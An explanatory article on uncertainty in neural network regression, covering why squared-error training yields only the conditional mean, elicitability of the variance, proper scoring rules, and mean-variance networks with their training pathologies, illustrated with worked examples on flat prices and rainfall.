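# Why point predictions from neural networks hide uncertainty, and how predictive distributions express it

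## Predicting a number and predicting a distribution

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other facts, such as the sale price of a house from its floor area and age. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805 as a way to determine comet orbits from noisy sightings. Carl Friedrich Gauss had already used it in 1801 to find the dwarf planet Ceres again after it disappeared in the sun's glare, according to *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Neural networks are now widely used for regression, and like Legendre's method, an ordinary regression network gives a single number for each case, called a point prediction.

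A point prediction, even one that is accurate on average, doesn't show how far the actual value is likely to be from it. Someone thinking of bidding on a house with a predicted price of 280,000 dollars will want to know whether comparable houses sell within 5,000 dollars of that figure or within 50,000. People who use predictions of tomorrow's rainfall or next year's peak river discharge need the same kind of information. *Adding Uncertainty to Neural Network Regression Tasks in the Geosciences* (Barnes, Barnes and Gordillo, 2021) lists both among the quantities that geoscientists might want to estimate. A predictive distribution provides this information by giving a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

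### Training a network to predict a number

The known facts about a case are the input, x, and the quantity to predict is the outcome, y. A model is a function from inputs to predictions, with adjustable numbers called weights. A simple model of house prices multiplies the floor area by one weight and the age by another, then adds a constant. A neural network chains many such steps. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes a deep network as a composition of shallow ones. The last layer of a regression network is usually a plain weighted sum because, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, regression needs outputs that can be any real number.

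Training requires a loss, which measures how bad the predictions are. The standard loss in regression is the squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. An error of 3 therefore adds nine times as much to the loss as an error of 1. The average of the squared errors over all training examples is the mean squared error.

Gradient descent then reduces the loss in small steps. The training program starts from random weights, draws a small batch of examples and computes a prediction for each. It calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it draws another batch and repeats the procedure, often many thousands of times. For a linear model with a single input, the update after one example is

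w ← w − η (ŷ − y) x

where ŷ is the prediction and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step (and absorbs a constant factor from the squared error). If the predicted price is too high, ŷ − y is positive, the weight on floor area falls, and the next prediction for that house lands closer to its real price. In a deep network the program has to multiply derivatives backwards through all the layers to obtain the gradient, but the step itself is the same.

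A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good predictions for new cases. A flexible network can fit accidental patterns in its training data, which is called overfitting. According to the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, performance on new examples usually improves at first, peaks, and then declines as training goes on. Practitioners therefore keep some examples, called held-out data, out of training. Barnes and colleagues, for instance, trained a network on 20,000 synthetic examples, used 2,500 others to decide when to stop, and tested the result on a further 2,500. The average error on such a test set is an unbiased estimate of the error on future cases, provided that the test examples come from the same distribution as those cases, according to the University of Edinburgh lecture notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*. In practice, this condition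 is easily broken.

### The spread of outcomes for a single input

Suppose that the only input is floor area, and that eight flats, all equally typical of their market, sold for the following prices.

| Floor area | Sale prices (thousands of dollars) | Conditional mean | Conditional variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m² | 188, 196, 204, 212 | 200 | 80 |
| 120 m² | 244, 268, 292, 316 | 280 | 720 |

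The four prices in a row, each with probability one quarter, form the conditional distribution of price for that floor area. Their average is the conditional mean, E[y | x]. The conditional variance, Var(y | x), is the average squared difference between the prices and that mean. For the smaller flats, the differences are −12, −4, 4 and 12, and their squares are 144, 16, 16 and 144, which average 80. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as price. It is about 9,000 dollars for the smaller flats and about 27,000 for the larger ones.

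Real data seldom repeat an input exactly, so the usual substitute is to group cases with similar inputs. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a synthetic set of 25,000 pairs. To see the distribution of y at x = 0.3, they collect every pair with x between 0.29 and 0.31 and draw a histogram. This works with one input variable, but with fifty, hardly any two cases are close in all of them, and a model has to infer the spread at one point from cases that differ from it in many ways.

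In the same example, there are many values of y at x = 0.3, and a point prediction could reasonably be their mean or their median. Barnes and colleagues prefer to predict the whole conditional distribution, because the mean, the median and the 90th percentile can all be calculated from it. They also distinguish data whose spread is the same for every input (homoscedastic) from data whose spread changes with the input (heteroscedastic). The data for the flats are heteroscedastic, since the conditional variance is nine times larger in one row than in the other.

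### Explained and unexplained variance

The law of total variance connects the spread within the rows to the spread of all the outcomes together. In words, the total variance equals the average of the conditional variances plus the variance of the conditional means. In symbols:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | x)] + Var(E[y | x])

For the eight flats, the average conditional variance is (80 + 720) / 2 = 400. The conditional means, 200 and 280, are each 40 away from the overall mean of 240, so their variance is 1,600. These add up to 2,000, which equals the variance of the eight prices. Floor area accounts for 1,600 of this, and the other 400 remains even for someone who knows both conditional means exactly.

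R-squared, written R², expresses how much of the total variance a set of predictions accounts for:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / Var(y)

A model that predicts 200 and 280 has a mean squared error of 400 and therefore an R² of 0.8. Its unexplained variance is 400, or 20 percent of the total. In practice, analysts compute both figures on held-out data, where a trained network will rarely match the conditional means perfectly. Any mismatch adds to the error:

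mean squared error = E[Var(y | x)] + average squared distance of the predictions from E[y | x]

If the model is wrong by 10 for both floor areas, its mean squared error on new sales from this market rises from 400 to 500, and the unexplained share of the variance rises from 20 to 25 percent. R² is negative when a model's mean squared error is larger than that from predicting the overall mean for every sale. The unexplained variance therefore cannot be lower than the average conditional variance, but the observed figure alone is not enough to determine how far a model is above that minimum.

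R² is also a limited description of uncertainty. It is a single average over all inputs, so the value of 0.8 hides the difference between the two rows. It also depends on the mix of cases. In a market with only the larger flats, the same correct prediction of 280 would have an R² of zero, because floor area would no longer vary. R² also scores only the point prediction. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, note that recent networks for tabular data, such as TabPFN and TabICL, output full predictive distributions, yet widely used benchmarks still rank them mainly by R² and root mean squared error. Such a ranking does not penalize a model that has a good mean but a badly wrong spread.

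### Data noise and model uncertainty

A prediction may miss for two broad reasons. Data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is scatter that remains however much data of the same kind one collects. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the right prediction rule, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers. The first is whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails. Even the best model of the toss can give only probabilities, so this uncertainty is data noise. The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who does not speak Swahili may be just as unsure, but this is model uncertainty because a dictionary removes the doubt.

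*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines data noise in regression as the conditional variance and treats all remaining uncertainty as epistemic. This epistemic uncertainty has at least two parts. One is how much the predictions would vary if the same method learned from a different sample of data. Another is bias, a systematic error that persists on average across such samples, for example because the model can fit only straight lines and the true relation is curved.

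The division depends on which inputs the model receives. Suppose that in each row of the table the two cheaper flats are in their original condition and the two more expensive ones have new kitchens. For a model whose only input is floor area, the effect of the kitchen is part of the data noise. With the same flats and prices, adding the kitchen as an input lowers the conditional variance from 80 to 16 for the smaller flats and from 720 to 144 for the larger ones. The average drops from 400 to 80, and the best achievable R² rises from 0.8 to 0.96.

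Gruber and colleagues derive this effect by applying the law of total variance to an omitted input. They also note that adding the missing input lowers the conditional variance on average but can raise it for some values of that input. A model without the input may therefore overstate the spread for some cases and understate it for others, even if its average is right. Data noise in the textbook examples of coins and dice also depends on the inputs. With exact measurements of a die's starting position and motion, the roll would be predictable, and no data noise would remain.

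However, extra inputs leave less data for each estimate. In the example, each conditional mean is now based on two sales instead of four. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that describing each case in more detail tends to lower data noise but raise model uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty "should not be seen as absolute notions".

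Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that model uncertainty can remain no matter how much training data is added. The paper's example has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair coin flip. Outcomes at input 0 are random and unrelated to the flip, while the outcome at input 1 equals it. A million training examples from input 0 would leave the outcome at input 1 as uncertain as before, but one observation at input 1 would reveal it. Young therefore distinguishes model uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from model uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. The example is artificial, but a firm that keeps collecting sales data on small flats to price large ones would be in a similar position.

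Some researchers think the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too coarse. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the literature uses each term for several different mathematical quantities, including the randomness of the process that generates the data and the uncertainty a model would retain after unlimited training. These two can differ because a model may rest on wrong assumptions. They propose starting from the decision and its loss, and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. For point predictions under squared error, this measure is the variance. The terms aleatoric and epistemic remain useful as long as the inputs, the model and the source of further data are clear.

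### Class probabilities and single numbers

A classifier predicts a category, and its ordinary output is already a predictive distribution. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* describes, the network computes one score for each class, and an operation called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A network that sorts days into "rain" and "no rain" might output 0.7 and 0.3. An ordinary regression network predicts a quantity and outputs a single number for it. For the flats it would output 200 or 280, and neither number indicates the variances of 80 and 720.

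A classifier's probabilities may be poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty doesn't match its actual errors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that image classifiers often assign high probability to a wrong answer. The probabilities also don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A probability of one half for heads is correct both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias is unknown. Users can still check a classifier's probabilities against outcomes, whereas a bare point prediction gives them no distribution to check.

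Researchers disagree about where a regression network's uncertainty estimate should come from. Some think the network should output the parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. Others think the weights should vary at random, so that differences between the resulting predictions reflect uncertainty about the prediction rule. A third group feeds random noise into the network and trains it with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one, so that repeated runs produce samples resembling real outcomes. A fourth group would keep the point prediction and estimate its uncertainty after training from its errors on held-out data.

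## Why training on squared error reveals nothing about spread

All four approaches address the same limitation. A network that minimizes squared error learns the conditional mean of the outcome, and the spread around that mean does not affect which prediction is best, as a short calculation shows.

### Splitting the squared error

Take one input x. Let m be the conditional mean E[y | x] and f the network's prediction. The error f − y is the sum of f − m and m − y, so its square is

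(f − y)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average over the outcomes that occur at this input. Both f and m are constants here, so (f − m)² stays as it is. The average of m − y is zero, because m is the mean of y, and the middle term disappears. The average of (m − y)² is the conditional variance. This leaves

E[(f − y)² | x] = (f − m)² + Var(y | x)

Changing the network's weights changes f but not m or Var(y | x), which are properties of the data. The derivative of the expected error with respect to f is 2(f − m), which does not include the variance. On average, gradient descent therefore moves the prediction towards m in the same way whether the outcomes lie close to m or far from it. Scattered outcomes make individual steps more erratic, since the gradient from one example is 2(f − y), but these fluctuations cancel on average and no output of the network represents their size.

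*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) gave an early account of this result for neural networks. It shows that, for a very flexible network with unlimited data, the function with the lowest squared error is the conditional mean of the outcome. The error that remains is the variance around that mean, averaged over all inputs. Least-squares training therefore approximates a mean for each input but only one overall variance.

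### Different weather, same prediction

Suppose exactly 10 mm of rain falls on a drizzle day. On a storm day, there is a 10 percent chance of 100 mm and otherwise no rain. The mean for a storm day is 0.1 × 100 = 10 mm, the same as for a drizzle day. The variance is 0 for the drizzle day and 0.1 × 90² + 0.9 × 10² = 900 for the storm day, so the storm day's standard deviation is 30 mm.

| Prediction | Expected squared error, drizzle day | Expected squared error, storm day |
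|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 mm | 0 | 900 |
| 20 mm | 100 | 1,000 |

For any given prediction, the average squared error is 900 higher on the storm day than on the drizzle day, so the same prediction is best for both. A well-trained network will output 10 for both kinds of day, even if its inputs distinguish them perfectly.

The best prediction under squared error can also be a value that never occurs. Suppose the outcome is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Predicting 0 always gives a squared error of 1, while predicting +1 gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Minimizing squared error therefore means predicting 0, which is always wrong. Bishop's practical example is robot inverse kinematics, the task of finding joint angles that bring a robot's hand to a given position. Two different sets of angles may both work, while their average puts the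 hand somewhere else.

### Squared error as a Gaussian likelihood

One reply is that squared error already describes a distribution. Suppose that the outcomes at each input follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean f(x) and standard deviation σ. The negative logarithm of the probability density at an outcome y is then

−log p(y | x) = (y − f(x))² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant

Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that minimize the sum of these terms over the training data. If σ is the same for all inputs, the weights affect only the squared errors, so maximum likelihood and least squares select the same function. In *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) derives this equivalence and notes that training with a fixed variance ignores any information about confidence in the predictions.

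The equivalence is correct, but it gives at most one spread for all inputs. Bishop shows that once f is fitted, the best σ² is the average squared difference between the training outcomes and their predictions. For the eight flats this is 400, which gives every flat a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars. The range within 20,000 dollars of the prediction contains all four prices of the smaller flats but only two of the four prices of the larger ones.

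Least squares also cannot test the assumption that the distribution is Gaussian. Bishop points out that the method cannot distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution with the same conditional mean and overall variance. A Gaussian with the storm day's mean of 10 and variance of 900 would give negative rainfall a probability of about 37 percent.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, measured how much worse a predictive distribution can be when its spread is the same for every input. They took two large chemistry models, UMA and AllScAIP, that predict the energies of molecules, and left their point predictions unchanged. With one variance for all molecules, the average negative log-likelihood on test data was 0.29 for UMA and −0.35 for AllScAIP, where lower is better. With a mixture of Gaussians whose widths depended on the molecule, the averages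 fell to −1.36 and −1.94. The mixture thus gave the true energies about five times the probability density, in geometric mean. But another estimator with a variable spread scored 2.07 on UMA, worse than the single variance, so a variable spread helps only when it is estimated well.

Even a single variance estimate is too low on average if it comes from the training data. Bishop and Qazaz, in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, explain this bias with a sample of N values from a Gaussian. The fitted mean absorbs some of the noise, so the maximum-likelihood variance is on average only (N − 1)/N of the true variance. With four values, it is on average 25 percent too low. In linear regression with p weights and equal noise everywhere, the factor is (N − p)/N, so with 50 weights and 100 examples the estimate is on average half the true variance.

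Modern networks can have enough weights to fit every training point exactly, including its noise. As Jordahn and colleagues describe, the training residuals then approach zero, and so does any variance estimated from them. Residuals on held-out data do not shrink this way.

### Why no loss on a single number yields the variance

No loss makes a network output the variance in the way that squared error makes it output the mean. Statisticians call a property of a distribution elicitable if there is a loss L(v, y) whose expected value is lowest only when v equals that property, for every distribution under consideration. The mean is elicitable because squared error is such a loss. A small example shows that no such loss exists for the variance.

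Suppose that a suitable loss did exist. If the outcome is always 0, its variance is 0, so L(v, 0) must be lowest at v = 0. If the outcome is always 2, its variance is again 0, so L(v, 2) must also be lowest at v = 0. Now let the outcome be 0 or 2 with equal probability. The expected loss is

½ L(v, 0) + ½ L(v, 2)

Both terms are lowest at v = 0, so their sum is too. But the variance is now 1, because the mean is 1 and each outcome is 1 away from it. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the wrong variance, whatever formula the loss uses.

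Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, states the general condition, which comes from Kent Osband's 1985 work. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, any mixture of them must have that value too. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, calculates how far the variance departs from this rule. Mixing two distributions of equal variance in shares λ and 1 − λ adds λ(1 − λ) times the squared difference of their means to the variance. In the example, this is ½ × ½ × 2² = 1. This added term is the variance of the conditional means in the law of total variance.

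Squared error can be used to learn the variance when the mean is known. Brehmer notes that if every distribution has mean zero, the variance is the average of y², and an average is elicitable. For any known mean m, the prediction of (y − m)² that minimizes expected squared error is the variance. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) accordingly describes the variance as conditionally elicitable given the mean. A second network can therefore learn the variance from the first network's squared residuals, if the first network's mean is accurate and overfitting has not distorted the residuals.

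It is less certain that the second network can reuse features computed by the first. Jordahn and colleagues give an example in which one input determines the mean and another determines only the spread. Training on squared error may remove information about the second input from the later layers, because that input does not help predict the mean. In their experiments, variance estimates based on intermediate layers were generally better than those based on the last layer. So a network can retain some information about spread internally even if its output contains none.

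### Learning the mean and variance together

The variance alone is not elicitable, but the pair of mean and variance is. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove this by way of two ordinary averages, the mean of y and the mean of y². A network with outputs a and b can learn both by minimizing

(a − y)² + (b − y²)²

The variance is then b − a². For the drizzle day, a is 10 and b is 100, which gives a variance of 0. For the storm day, a is again 10, but b is 0.1 × 100² = 1,000, and the variance is 900. Writing b as v + a² turns the same expression into a loss on the mean a and the variance v:

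(a − y)² + (v + a² − y²)²

This works because each pair (a, b) corresponds to exactly one pair (a, v). Gneiting presents the general principle, also due to Osband, that a one-to-one change of this kind preserves elicitability. The loss above requires the average of y⁴ to be finite, but Fissler and Ziegel use a variant that requires only a finite variance.

The example of 0 and 2 is no longer an obstacle. An outcome that is always 0 has mean and variance (0, 0), and one that is always 2 has (2, 0). Because these pairs differ, the condition on mixtures does not apply, and the equal mixture can have the pair (1, 1).

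In practice, small errors in a or b can cause large errors in the variance, b − a², because it is a small difference between two large numbers. For the larger flats, with prices in thousands of dollars, a is 280 and b is 79,120, so the variance is 720. An error of 1 percent in b is about 791, which is more than the variance itself. Neural networks more often use another joint loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood with a learned variance, which is also lowest only at the true mean and variance, according to *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025).

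### Absolute error and the median

Training on absolute error, the unsquared distance between prediction and outcome, makes the network predict the median instead of the mean. On a storm day the median is 0. Predicting 0 gives an expected absolute error of 10, while predicting 10 gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18. The network would output 10 for the drizzle day and 0 for the storm day, but this difference does not measure spread. If the chance of 100 mm rose from 10 to 40 percent, the median would still be 0, while the variance would rise from 900 to 2,400. If outcomes of −1 and +1 are equally likely, all predictions between them have the same expected absolute error, so the loss does not determine a single prediction.

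A simulation by Gneiting shows why the loss should match the quantity being forecast. In 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset, one forecaster knows the process and always gives the true conditional mean, while a pessimist predicts 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and the informed forecaster gives the mean, which is more than twice the median.

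Predicting the most likely value, or mode, does not solve the problem either. Brehmer cites a proof that the mode is not elicitable, even though it meets the condition on mixtures. Quantiles are elicitable, but conveying spread again takes two numbers, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. Pourkamali-Anaraki describes how to train networks to predict these percentiles with a loss that penalizes predictions that are too high and too low unequally.

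### When the mean is enough for a decision

Gneiting sets out the standard rule of decision theory, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. If the cost or benefit of every action changes in proportion to the outcome, only the mean matters. A water company that can store all the rain and sell each millimeter at a fixed price expects the same revenue from a drizzle day as from a storm day. The mean is also the best prediction when the cost of an error is its square. Even then, the expected cost is 0 on a drizzle day and 900 on a storm day, and anyone who must set aside money for errors needs to know that difference.

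The mean is not enough to decide what to do when costs change abruptly. Suppose a town floods if more than 50 mm of rain falls, causing 100,000 dollars of damage, and hiring pumps for 5,000 dollars prevents the damage. On a storm day the expected damage is 10,000 dollars, so the pumps are worth hiring, but on a drizzle day they are a waste of money. The point prediction is 10 mm in both cases, so the town cannot use it to tell them apart.

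Adding the variance would solve this problem, but not every problem like it. A day with a 1 in 8 chance of 40 mm, a 1 in 32 chance of 160 mm, and otherwise no rain has the same mean (10) and variance (900) as the storm day. But its chance of a flood is only about 3 percent, so the expected damage is 3,125 dollars and the pumps cost more than they save. The town needs the probability of more than 50 mm, and other users will need other probabilities. An accurate predictive distribution can supply all of them.

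### Proper scoring rules

A network that outputs a distribution needs a loss that compares a whole distribution with a single outcome. Such a loss is a scoring rule, S(P, y), where P is the stated distribution and y the outcome. Following the definition in Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a scoring rule is proper if, for all distributions P and Q,

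E[S(Q, y)] ≤ E[S(P, y)] when y follows Q

A scoring rule is proper if, when Q is the true distribution, no other predicted distribution has a lower expected score than Q. It is strictly proper if every other predicted distribution has a higher expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite sign, so that higher scores are better, and observe that proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

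Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance of rain is 10 percent, the expected score is (p − 0.1)² + 0.09, which is lowest when the forecaster honestly states p = 0.1. The absolute difference |p − y| is not a proper score, because its expected value is 0.1 + 0.8p, which is lowest when the forecaster declares rain impossible (p = 0).

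The Brier score is a squared error. It works for yes-or-no events because their mean is the probability p of "yes", which determines the whole distribution, including its variance, p(1 − p). The mean amount of rain, however, does not determine the spread. Applying squared error to the mean of a stated rainfall distribution therefore gives a scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper. On a storm day, a forecast of exactly 10 mm has the same expected score, 900, as the true distribution. Fissler and Ziegel note that any loss designed for a single property can fail to be strictly proper in this way, because many distributions may share the same value of that property.

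Waghmare and Ziegel show that, in regression, a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if, for every relation between inputs and outcomes, its expected value is lowest only when the predicted distributions match the true conditional ones. (They may differ at inputs that occur with probability zero.) The logarithmic score, which is the negative log of the predicted density at the outcome, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are both strictly proper. But they weigh departures from the true distribution differently, and even with unlimited data, two strictly proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better.

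## First view: the network should output the parameters of a distribution

A regression network needs only one more output to give a predictive distribution. The first output is the predicted mean μ, the second is the predicted variance σ², and together they define a Gaussian for each input. David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed this design in 1994. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the basis of many modern methods for estimating uncertainty in regression.

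Supporters of this view treat the spread as another function of the input that a network can learn from data. The network computes the mean and variance in a single pass, so predicting a distribution takes hardly more computation than predicting a point. The distribution has an explicit density, from which a user can calculate the probability of any range of outcomes. Since the variance depends on the input, the network can output a variance of 80 for the smaller flats and 720 for the larger ones. This variance is meant to describe noise in the data, not uncertainty about the network's weights, which is one reason researchers often combine several mean-variance networks in an ensemble.

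### The Gaussian loss and its gradients

The usual training loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, with a variance that now depends on the input:

L = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant

The second term penalizes errors relative to the stated variance. On its own, it would be minimized by an enormous variance for every input, but the first term grows with the variance. For the eight flats, with both means correct, a single variance of 400 gives an average loss of 3.50 (leaving out the constant). Variances of 80 and 720 lower it to 3.24, which means the probability density at the actual prices is about 29 percent higher, in geometric mean.

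Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, base their analysis on the gradients of this loss. For a single example they are

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

The second gradient is zero when the variance equals the squared error. Over many outcomes at the same input, it averages to zero when the variance equals the mean squared error, which is the conditional variance if μ is correct. The first gradient is the error divided by the variance, so a given error changes μ less when the variance is larger. The table shows this for an error of 2.

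| Predicted variance | Strength of the pull on the mean | Gradient for the variance | Effect of a training step on the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.5 | Rises quickly |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | Stays the same |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.023 | Falls slowly |

An error of 2 produces a gradient of magnitude 2 with respect to the mean when the predicted variance is 1, but only 0.125 when the variance is 16. A variance that has become too large also shrinks slowly, because the gradient with respect to the variance has σ⁴ in the denominator.

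Dividing by the variance makes sense when the scatter really is noise. Prices of larger flats vary more around their mean, so one sale is weaker evidence of that mean, and the loss gives it one ninth of the weight of a smaller flat's sale. Statisticians use the same weighting in weighted least squares.

### Hard cases lose their influence on training

But the predicted variance grows in response to any error, including errors that remain only because the network hasn't learned the pattern yet. Seitzer and colleagues show the consequence using a sine curve of height 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit after about 100,000 updates. A network trained with the Gaussian loss still fit one region badly after 10 million updates, and changing the optimizer and architecture did not fix the problem.

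At first, the network fits roughly a straight line through the wave, and the predicted variance rises to match the large errors. Errors above and below the line cancel, so there is little pressure to bend it. Then the network begins to follow the curve in one part of the input range, where the errors shrink and the variance shrinks with them. If the variance keeps pace with the squared error, the pull on the mean is roughly one divided by the error. An error of 0.1 then pulls with strength 10 and an error of 2 with strength 0.5, whereas under squared error the pulls would be 0.1 and 2. The well-fitted part therefore increasingly dominates the updates as it improves, and the rest of the curve hardly affects them.

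Seitzer and colleagues compare this to sampling the hard cases less often. In the sine example, the effective probability of drawing a given point from the badly fitted region was about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling.

The same thing happened in a simulated task where the network had to predict how an object would slide when an agent acted on it. The Gaussian loss produced very accurate predictions for easy cases and high variances for a fraction of hard ones, which then had little influence on training. The neglected cases were the most important in the data because they captured nontrivial physical interactions. A user who saw only the high variance would have attributed it to noise.

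### The variance collapses when the fit is exact

A network that fits its training data too well has the opposite problem. If the prediction for a training example is exactly right, the second term of the loss is zero and only ½ log σ² remains. This is 0 at a variance of 1, −2.3 at 0.01 and −4.6 at 0.0001, and it falls without limit as the variance approaches zero, so training pushes the network toward ever greater certainty about that example. If the network then predicts a variance of 0.0001 for a similar new case and its error is 1, the second term adds 5,000 to the loss for that case.

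Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that if a sufficiently flexible network fits even one example perfectly, the loss has no minimum, so no best-fitting weights exist. Training also becomes unstable as the predicted variance shrinks. At zero error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²), which grows from 0.5 at a variance of 1 to 5,000 at a variance of 0.0001. Stirn and colleagues credit Takahashi and colleagues with identifying this instability in 2018.

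### Reweighting the loss

To address the neglect of hard cases, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by σ^(2β), where σ² is the predicted variance and β is between 0 and 1. The training program treats this factor as a constant when it calculates gradients, so the network can't lower the loss by changing the factor. The size of the gradient with respect to the predicted mean becomes the error divided by σ^(2−2β). For an error of 2 and a variance of 16, that is 0.125 with β = 0 (the ordinary Gaussian loss), 0.5 with β = 0.5, and 2 with β = 1, the same as under squared error.

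They tested the loss, which they call β-NLL, on 12 standard regression datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The table gives the number of datasets on which each loss was best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

| Training loss | Accuracy of the mean (root mean squared error) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian loss (β = 0) | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| β = 0.5 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
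| β = 1 | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Squared error only | 12 of 12 | No variance |

A higher β made the predicted means more accurate, but the predictive distribution was best at intermediate values. Seitzer and colleagues suggest starting with 0.5. In a simulated robot-arm task, that setting lowered the root mean squared error from 0.00163 to 0.00096, slightly below the 0.00103 from squared-error training, and raised the log-likelihood from 18.7 to 24.7. On the UCI data, though, learning a variance usually still made the mean somewhat less accurate.

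### Separating the gradients

Stirn and colleagues avoid that drawback entirely. They train the mean output with the ordinary squared-error gradient, without dividing it by the variance. They also stop the variance gradient from reaching the layers that the two outputs share, so it updates only the variance output's own layers. If this network and one trained on squared error alone start from the same weights and draw the same batches, every update to the mean's weights is the same in both, and so are their predicted means.

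The difference can be large. Stirn and colleagues scaled the outcomes of 11 UCI datasets to a variance of 1 and compared root mean squared errors on held-out data. On the naval propulsion dataset, the Gaussian loss gave an error of 0.533 and the separated gradients gave 0.025. On the yacht resistance dataset, the errors were 0.657 and 0.023. The separated gradients had the lowest mean error, or tied for it, on all 11 datasets.

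The results for the predicted distribution are less convincing. The method also won or tied on log-likelihood for all 11 datasets, but this count excludes every competitor with a significantly less accurate mean, as well as the baseline whose variance is fixed at 1. On the Boston housing data, that baseline had an average log-likelihood of −0.97, against −17.4 for the separated gradients. It was also ahead on the concrete data (−0.95 against −2.81) and the carbon data (−2.76 against −9.49). Scores this low usually mean that some variances are far too small, which separating the gradients doesn't prevent, even though it protects the mean.

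Another drawback of the method is that only squared error trains the shared layers, so they may lose information about spread. Jordahn and colleagues describe the same risk for variance outputs fitted after training.

### Regularizing the mean and the variance

Wong-Toi and colleagues address the collapse with regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss and so favors smoother functions. They use separate penalties for the network that predicts the mean and the network that predicts the variance. If both penalties are weak, the mean passes through every training point and the predicted variance shrinks to zero. If the penalty is too strong on the mean network and too weak on the variance network, the mean becomes a flat line and the variance network models the whole pattern in the data as noise. Small changes in the penalties can abruptly switch a model from one state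 to the other, which they liken to a phase transition in physics.

Good fits lie in a region between these states. Searching a grid of 20 strengths for each penalty would mean training 400 models. Wong-Toi and colleagues found that a line through the grid reliably crosses the good region, so 20 models are enough. Along this line, the mean's share of the penalty rises with the total penalty. They support the finding with equations that describe the mean and variance as general functions, not tied to a particular network, and with experiments on simulated and real data.

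In a comparison with β-NLL on six datasets, their method had a lower squared error for the mean on five, and its predicted standard deviations matched the actual errors better on all six. But the size of the gap reflects the training setup as much as the methods. On the concrete data, β-NLL had an average squared error of 15.0 across six runs, with a standard deviation of 28.8, while their method had 0.11. Stirn and colleagues, who also standardized the outcome, obtained a root mean squared error of 0.27 with β-NLL on the same data, a squared error of about 0.07. On the housing data, the regularized model's squared error was 1.22, which is worse than the error of about 1 from always predicting the overall mean of a standardized outcome. Evidently, a mean-variance network can work well or fail badly on the same data, depending on how carefully its developers tune it.

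### Distributions with other shapes

A Gaussian has only one symmetric peak, however well the network is trained, so it can't describe the storm day, which brings either no rain or 100 mm. A network can instead output the parameters of a more flexible distribution.

| Type of output | Numbers given for each input | Shapes it can represent | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mean and variance | One symmetric peak | No skew, heavy tails or second peak |
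| Student-t | Center, scale and degrees of freedom | One symmetric peak with heavy tails | No skew or second peak |
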